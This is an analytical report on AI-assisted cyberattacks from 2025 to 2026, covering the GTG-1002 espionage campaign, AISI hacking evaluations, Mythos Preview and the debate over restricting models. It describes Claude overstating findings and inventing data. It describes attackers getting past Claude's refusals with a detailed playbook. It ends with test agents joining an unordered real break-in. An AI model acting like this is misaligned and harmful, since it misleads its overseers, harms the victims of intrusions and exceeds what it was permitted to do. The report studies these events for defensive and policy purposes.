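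Within days of the report's release, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence head, gave further reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Klein added that he could not disclose everything. On 17 December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath before two congressional subcommittees that the operators also observed lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays, according to the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security,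 2026). Another country's spies could imitate these working hours, so the overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. The attacks therefore probably began in early September. An automated check flagged the activity. Investigators had found another Chinese group, which had used Claude against Vietnam for nine months, by actively hunting for misuse. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham answered that the group had concealed where its traffic came from and had split the work into pieces that each looked harmless.

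### Six phases and the approvals between them

The group had built a framework around Claude Code that tracked each attack, gave separate copies of Claude one small job at a time, and used the results to choose the next job. Claude mainly ran freely available programs that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators misled Claude about their purpose.

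| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Very little | Chose the target and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Reviewed the results |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Identified a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code would work | Approved the actual break-in |
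| 4. Passwords and spread | Collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded every stage | Could use the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each of the 30 targets had needed six decisions, and each decision had taken 20 minutes, the longest review in Anthropic's examples, the total would have been 60 hours. One person working full time could do that in two weeks.

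Human operators didn't approve every important step. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, an operator reviewed Claude's work only after Claude had created an account the group could use to return later. In the example of a break-in, Claude tested the flaw on the target before anyone approved exploiting it.

It is also unclear how much Claude needed the human approvals. Graham testified that the attack still fundamentally required a human operator at several points. But the approvals partly reflect how the group chose to build its framework, and it had good reason to want them because Claude was unreliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they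 had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A gang that cared less about mistakes or exposure could have removed the approvals and accepted more failures. Google did not report an attack with no human in the loop until 2026.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic's central claim is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but the company has described that work in different ways. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort". The 80 to 90% figure referred to the campaign in the shorter post, and to the campaign's tasks in Graham's written testimony. The company based the estimate on the pace, number and pattern of the requests to Claude, but did not publish the calculation.

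The report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. The human share of the time is the operator's minutes divided by the operator's and Claude's minutes combined.

| | Finding and exploiting a flaw | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Human share, both at their shortest | 2 ÷ 62 = 3.2% | 5 ÷ 125 = 4.0% |
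| Human share, both at their longest | 10 ÷ 250 = 4.0% | 20 ÷ 380 = 5.3% |
| Lowest possible human share | 2 ÷ 242 = 0.8% | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% |
| Highest possible human share | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14.3% |
| Human share of the listed steps | 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5% | 2 ÷ 11 = 18.2% |

If shorter jobs needed shorter reviews, people's work made up about 3 to 5% of the total time, well below the stated 10 to 20%. The share never reaches 20%, and it passes 10% only when a slow review follows a fast job, such as ten minutes of review after a break-in that took Claude less than an hour and a half.

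Counting steps gives a different answer. Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator for the break-in, and nine and two for the database theft. Claude therefore took 87.5% and 82% of the steps, both within the stated range of 80 to 90%. This suggests that the range is roughly a share of tasks, as Graham described it. Two examples can't settle this, because the percentages depend on how finely Anthropic divided the work.

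Someone who counted every request sent to Claude's servers would put the human share close to zero. At its peak Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's post at first said "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected this a day later.)

None of these counts measures skill. Choosing a target may take only a moment, yet the whole operation depends on it. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. They also had to connect Claude to the other programs and make everything run together. Anthropic's figures come from the use of Claude, so they would miss whatever the group did elsewhere, such as discussing targets, setting up servers or reading the stolen documents. People therefore probably did more than 10 to 20% of the whole operation.

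For defenders, the more useful number is how many attacks one skilled person can run. If people still do 20% of the work, the same staff can handle five times as many operations as before, or ten times as many if they do 10%. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which fits the upper end. Checking Claude's false claims would lower the multiple, but Anthropic has not said by how much.

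### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers did not believe Anthropic, or thought it had exaggerated. Their most concrete complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report held nothing defenders could act on, and that they could already detect the off-the-shelf methods it described. A specialist in offensive security who goes by djnn made a similar case in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Threat reports normally cover the attackers' tools, what they took and how to recognise them, and djnn found almost nothing in this one that anyone could verify.

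Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the public. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information.

If existing defences already detect the tools, as Beaumont said, other organisations lost little protection when Anthropic withheld the indicators, but they did lose the chance to check its account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for coming forward but wrote that it remained unknown which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, and where the model had made things up. Without such details, Easterly wrote, defenders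 will find it harder to learn from the case and anticipate the next one.

A second group of critics accepted that the attack had happened but doubted that it mattered. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) pointed to the low success rate and asked whether the group would have done better with more people and less AI. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17% of its targets. But nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organisations, and some attempts may have been unfinished because Anthropic interrupted the campaign. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes a few minutes of human time. The article also compared AI with the toolkit Metasploit, which it said did not make attacks meaningfully worse. But Metasploit needs a human operator, whereas Claude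 operated such tools itself in this campaign.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Tentler misread the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did rather than how often it succeeded. Anthropic also reported invented passwords and failed intrusions, which sounds much like the experience he described. Legitimate testers were getting results by then too. Earlier in 2025, an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboards of companies such as HackerOne, which pay people to find flaws in software.

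Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Anthropic was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had made bold claims about an earlier model's ability to find software flaws, but a researcher then pointed out that the model appeared to have hallucinated both the flaw and the fix.

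Anthropic did have something to gain, because it sells AI and its report ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence. But the report also disclosed that spies had misused Anthropic's product to break into companies and governments, which is bad publicity. LeCun had an interest as well, because Meta had released open-weight models. And Graham urged Congress to take three measures immediately: government testing of models, better sharing of threat information and wider use of AI by defenders. None of them is a ban on open models. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to distrust the report's superlatives, such as "first documented case", but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic invented the campaign.

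It is stranger that Chinese spies used an American product at all. A well-known researcher called the Grugq asked why they had to, if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would build its own tool, and suggested that this group may have wanted publicity to show Washington what it could do. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. The group's efforts to hide also make it less likely that it wanted to be caught.

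The public evidence for this campaign comes almost entirely from Anthropic. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes more than 20 techniques that the group used, but it relies on Anthropic for all of them, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, describing a "likely China nexus". Graham's testimony carries more weight than a company post because it was under oath, although the subcommittees did not examine the underlying records.

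Outsiders have since documented a similar operation. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an unprotected folder on a machine in Hong Kong while tracking servers they had already linked to known malware. Paganini (2026), in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, reported that the folder held 2,431 files, including victims' source code, attack scripts and operators' logs with notes in Chinese. Chinese attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate attacks that breached government systems. This makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 much more plausible, without proving it, and weakens the argument that Chinese hackers would have no reason to use Claude.

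Anthropic's September 2026 threat report also met the critics' main demand by including indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

### How large a step, and who could see it

The campaign was better organised than the summer's extortion case. In both cases an agent worked inside victims' networks with familiar tools. The extortionist had stayed closely involved, but GTG-1002 had written software to run the agents, so its operators could attack several targets in parallel and check in only at the approval points. According to Anthropic, the summer intrusions began with compromised remote-access gateways, while in the later campaign Claude found flaws in the targets by itself and exploited them. The attacker was also now a state, and it targeted large technology companies and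 governments.

Existing kinds of defence still applied to this campaign. An organisation that had responded to the August report by closing exposed gateways, installing patches faster and limiting the access a stolen password gave would also have been a harder target for GTG-1002. In this respect the summer case was a precursor incident, but defenders had at most a few weeks between the August report and GTG-1002's first attacks.

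The November report came too late for the roughly 30 targets, but it could still help organisations that less skilled groups might attack next. Anyone could already get Claude Code and the hacking tools, so the remaining obstacle was the framework, which had taken a capable team to build. Anthropic expected the methods to spread. Hunt.io's discovery came seven months later, although other groups may have been using similar frameworks sooner without anyone noticing. An adaptation buffer of seven months is long enough to be useful to a company that can change its systems quickly, but it is short for a hospital or a small town.

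The victims could have noticed the intrusions, since the tools were ordinary ones, but anyone outside Anthropic would have found it harder to recognise that an AI was doing the work. Several requests per second suggest automation, but conventional scanning software is just as fast. Outsiders do sometimes detect the use of AI. On 8 October 2025, five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity wrote with high confidence that a different group, believed to have links to China, was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity inferred this from the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, and it published the kind of indicators that Anthropic left out.

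Volexity therefore relied partly on the AI's mistakes, and Hunt.io on an operator who had left a folder open. Such clues will become rarer as models improve and attackers grow more careful. It is also hard to tell from them how much of an attack the AI ran. Anthropic could estimate this only because the requests passed through its servers. If GTG-1002 had chosen to run an open-weight model on its own machines, the targets might have recorded unusually active intruders, but the public would probably have learned nothing about the AI's role.

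### The warning reaches Congress

On 26 November, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee held the hearing five weeks after the report came out, and Graham spoke for the company. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described the operation as "partially autonomous", which is more accurate than much of what committee members later said.

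At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said that complex attacks could now proceed with little or no human interaction. Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government "against our country". Graham said in written testimony that human operators had made the key decisions, and described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Several members evidently understood that something serious had happened but were mistaken about what it was.

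Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA had into such incidents, and Graham did not know. Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had been working with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one. Anthropic had contacted authorities in September, but its witness could not describe how a warning from an AI company reaches CISA, which helps protect American power stations and hospitals. Asked whether threat information was moving fast enough, Graham said it "should always happen faster and more".

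Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, gave the hearing an example of a company learning from an attack. After Chinese attackers broke into Google in 2009, the company completely rebuilt its security on the principle now called zero trust, under which a system keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network. Google had been a victim itself and had the money and engineers for such a project, whereas most of the organisations that needed to learn from GTG-1002 had not been its victims and lacked those resources.

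Several Democrats used the campaign to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China. Graham did not comment on the decision, but warned that with similar computing power Chinese laboratories could train models that match or surpass American ones at hacking, and that attacks by those models would be harder to detect.

Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, closed it by calling the campaign a wake-up call and asking whether people would later find that "we" had heeded the warning. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyberthreats was due to expire six weeks later, on 30 January 2026. CISA had lost hundreds of employees during the year.

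## December 2025 to June 2026: laboratory tests show abilities not yet seen in attacks

Until the end of 2025, defenders learned what AI could do for attackers mainly from past attacks. Tests before a model's release can warn them earlier, so that the adaptation buffer begins with a laboratory result instead of an attack.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023 and publishes many of its results. It doesn't sell models, so its measurements are a useful check on AI companies' claims.

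### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest test is an isolated challenge, called "capture the flag", in which the model has to retrieve a piece of text that the tester has hidden in a deliberately flawed system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its challenges from beginner to expert level. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These challenges are easy to score, but each one tests a single skill, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps in the right order.

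AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. Neither range has a security team, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so both are easier to attack than a well-run company would be.

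Testers can also use real software. Some give a model old flaws that vendors have already patched and ask it to write an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid. Others let the model search current software for unreported flaws. This is closest to what an attacker does, but it is hard to score because nobody knows how many flaws remain, and the number a model finds depends partly on how much its owner spends on the search.

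### Time horizons and doubling times

To estimate how much expert work a model can replace, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a set success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself needed.

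AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

horizon after t months = horizon at the start × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over a year.

| What doubled | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AISI's cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
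| "Cyber capabilities", according to Anthropic in November 2025 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Length of AISI's cyber tasks, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Length of software engineering tasks, from data by the research non-profit METR | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Anthropic's figure is hard to compare with the others because Anthropic did not explain, in its post on the espionage campaign, whether a score or the length of a task had doubled. METR's tasks cover programming in general, but hacking draws on many of the same skills, so AISI treats METR's similar result as support for its own.

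AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. But only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, few humans have been timed on those six, and other experts might have been faster or slower. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to keep old and new models comparable. Attackers have no such limit, and when AISI removes it, the newest models pass so many tasks that a time horizon can't be calculated.

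Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours, a 30-fold increase, would take almost five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates how far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend if Sonnet 4.5 was below the fitted curve. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

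Some published rates are much faster. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and added up how much each model could steal in a simulation. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since. A year at the second rate would multiply the total by more than 100,000. This growth can't measure general hacking ability, because one rich contract can add millions of dollars to the total. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in the set, for $35 million, so a better model could add little.

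### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance.

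Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security and often used to run firewalls, let an outsider crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video program included in many other products. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

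For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document. Once a flaw was fixed, Anthropic could release the document, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. Until then, readers could not verify most of the "thousands" of flaws.

Anthropic withheld the model because it expected the same abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. It gave early access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to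 $100 million in free use and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Most of these organisations make widely used software, so giving them the small number of places is sensible. A hospital does not need access to Mythos Preview if the makers of its operating system use the model and send out a patch, although the hospital still has to install it. This approach does little for badly configured networks, or for software that a water utility commissioned 15 years ago from a company that no longer exists. In October 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals through three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those tiers.

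Glasswing deliberately uses the adaptation buffer, much as Toner recommended. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. That would make the buffer roughly 7 to 13 months from the April announcement, compared with zero at best for the criminal's agent that Anthropic reported in August 2025.

For part of what Mythos Preview could do, though, the buffer was much shorter, as outside tests showed.

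### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step test "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed another test, "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

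AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI would not say whether the model could do the same against a well-defended network.

A few weeks later AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the model had improved.

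GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched by early June, also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April. The ability to take over a small undefended network had therefore moved from a restricted model to a commercial product within two months. OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts, so the risk was lower than it would have been with an open-weight release.

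### A step or a jump?

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "leap", and some observers thought this was marketing. To check, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and drew the trend since early 2025 in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about seven months earlier than the trend predicted, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

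Epoch AI also found that people disagreed partly because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while others used the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Several older benchmarks were also too close to solved to distinguish the two models.

The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, and the evidence for a jump in this ability is strong. ExploitGym, a benchmark led by university researchers, contains 898 patched flaws from widely used software and gives a model two hours to turn each one into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 cases, and no other model did so in the same setup. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the academics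 who built ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

Serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations rose to 3.6 times their 2025 level in May. *Scaling Intelligence*, a commentary by Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites 271 flaws that Mozilla found in its Firefox browser in one evaluation. But Glasswing brought a great deal of money as well as a new model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has pointed to it. The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

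So the improvement was probably abrupt in writing exploits and more gradual in finding flaws. The distinction matters for defenders because attackers can learn about a flaw from every patch. The skill and time needed to turn that knowledge into an attack often protected organisations that patched slowly, but AI has greatly reduced both. Epoch AI therefore expects that if these abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

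The result only partly supports the gradual-warning assumption. The trend pointed in the right direction well in advance, but a company that had used it to schedule its defences for November would have been seven months late.

### The newest models outgrow the tests

By the summer of 2026, testers were running out of hard tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater also said his team already considered those benchmarks useless by late 2025. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

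The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a series of harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route through the network. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

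GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That result alone gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under the test conditions is at least 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, AISI had switched off the safeguards that a member of the public would face, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

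Still, in April the best model in the world had compromised a weakly defended network three times out of ten, and by December a better-protected one was being compromised every time. AISI, which is responsible for tracking this progress, admitted that the pace had surprised it (AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience now (reported in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

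### What attackers were doing: the Mexican breach

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the largest publicly known AI-assisted attack was much less advanced. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attackers' conversations with Claude in a publicly accessible place while testing new ways to look for hackers.

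In February, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported a theft of 150 gigabytes. Gambit named victims including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. Its technical report in April put the total at nine agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reported that the thieves took tax data on 195 million "identities", 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of property records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the tax figure must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

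Claude resisted at first. The attackers claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to report flaws, but they also wanted to delete the records of their activity. Claude replied that honest bounty hunters don't need to hide what they do. The attackers then stopped arguing and succeeded by giving it a detailed playbook to follow. Getting past the safeguards took about 40 minutes, although Claude still refused some later requests.

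The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 was 80 to 90%, though the two figures may not count the same things. The attackers also wrote a program that passed data from 305 internal servers through GPT-4.1 and produced 2,597 reports, which they gave back to Claude to help choose the next targets. OpenAI said its tools had refused attempts to break its rules. The tools may have refused some requests and still processed the server data, because a request to summarise what is on a server can look innocent.

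Gambit stood to gain from a dramatic story, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had got into its systems. But Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the attackers had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and banned the accounts, so the core of the story does not depend on Gambit alone.

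In the same month, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries.

The Mexican attackers directed the work throughout and used models that anyone could pay for. Two months after they stopped, Mythos Preview was taking over AISI's practice network without human direction. This gap exists partly because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Attackers also had little reason to hurry, because a criminal who can get into a tax authority with an ordinary subscription and 40 minutes of persuasion doesn't need a model that can find 27-year-old flaws in OpenBSD.

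In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described the same pattern and reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected it to end within months. Horne's reason was that AI can now find and exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long.

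These test results are a useful warning because they come before the harm. They are also easy to ignore, because a finance director who asks how many companies have suffered such an attack will hear a reassuringly low number. A precursor incident like the Mexican breach might persuade a finance director to take the warning seriously. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, pointed out that people with that much access could have destroyed the data as easily as they copied it.

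### Should governments restrict the models?

Mythos Preview raised the question of whether a company should decide alone who gets such a model. The American journalist Derek Thompson took up this question on 6 May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, where he discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay calling AI a normal technology. He praised the essay and agreed that the economy looked normal enough, with average growth and unemployment under 5%.

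Thompson disagreed with them about danger. All general-purpose technologies bring risks that are hard to predict from earlier technologies, but AI's abilities emerge in ways that surprise even the people who build it. Thompson argued that if AI is abnormal in this sense, the government must adopt "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, but did not say which products the government should stop or who would decide.

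Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it addresses harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause those harms, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They argue that such measures can be justified but need stronger reasons than ordinary measures do.

Their main objection is that restriction gains very little time. AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear controls enforceable, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To prolong that gap, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, then do the same for the next technology. They recall that the United States once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer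 for releasing it. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They would rather put the effort into resilience, which they consider far less burdensome. Under their proposal, governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and for bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. They called Glasswing important but insufficient. They also said their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, not crime.

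Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which makes one of their arguments weaker than it looks. They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, that anyone could download them, and that defenders ended up benefiting most. This is true of finding flaws, but the history of such tools is much less reassuring about writing exploits. The same kind of tools ran the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw, and they don't take over a company's network by themselves.

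A few extra months could also turn a negative adaptation margin positive for a browser maker that can fix a flaw in weeks, but would change almost nothing for a hospital that needs two years to replace its old systems.

The two sides are closer in practice than the word "extraordinary" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and Thompson did not ask for a permanent ban. They disagree about what a government would do when the few months ran out. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that it would keep tightening controls. Yet they admit that resilience needs many agencies, legislators and companies to work together, that the US federal government is bad at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. Even an inexpensive policy protects no one if nobody carries it out, and this is the best argument for Thompson's side in the exchange.

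The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* in 2026. It was not meant to recommend policies, but its analysis supports Kapoor and Narayanan's position on restriction. According to the report, controls on models and chips may gain time but are unlikely to last, because the technology spreads by too many routes. Long-term security will therefore depend more on resilience.

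The Academies were more pessimistic about the near term. They expect AI to favour attackers first, because it can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw, write an exploit or deceive an employee, and speed up those that remain. Defenders have to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams and install a fix without breaking anything, and AI shortens that work much less. The advantage could later shift to defenders, because they can see the whole of their own systems and AI could eventually watch, test and repair those systems continuously, which an outsider would find hard to match.

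The Academies compared the situation with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Major break-ins eventually led to safer programming, reporting rules, cyber insurance and a new profession, which is roughly what supporters of the gradual-warning assumption hope will happen. But the weaknesses persisted for years, and the Academies note that society now depends far more on its computers and that attackers' abilities are growing much faster.

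## July to December 2026: attacks by AI agents multiply

### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability led to a real attack. Hundreds of the agents being tested on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, joined a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

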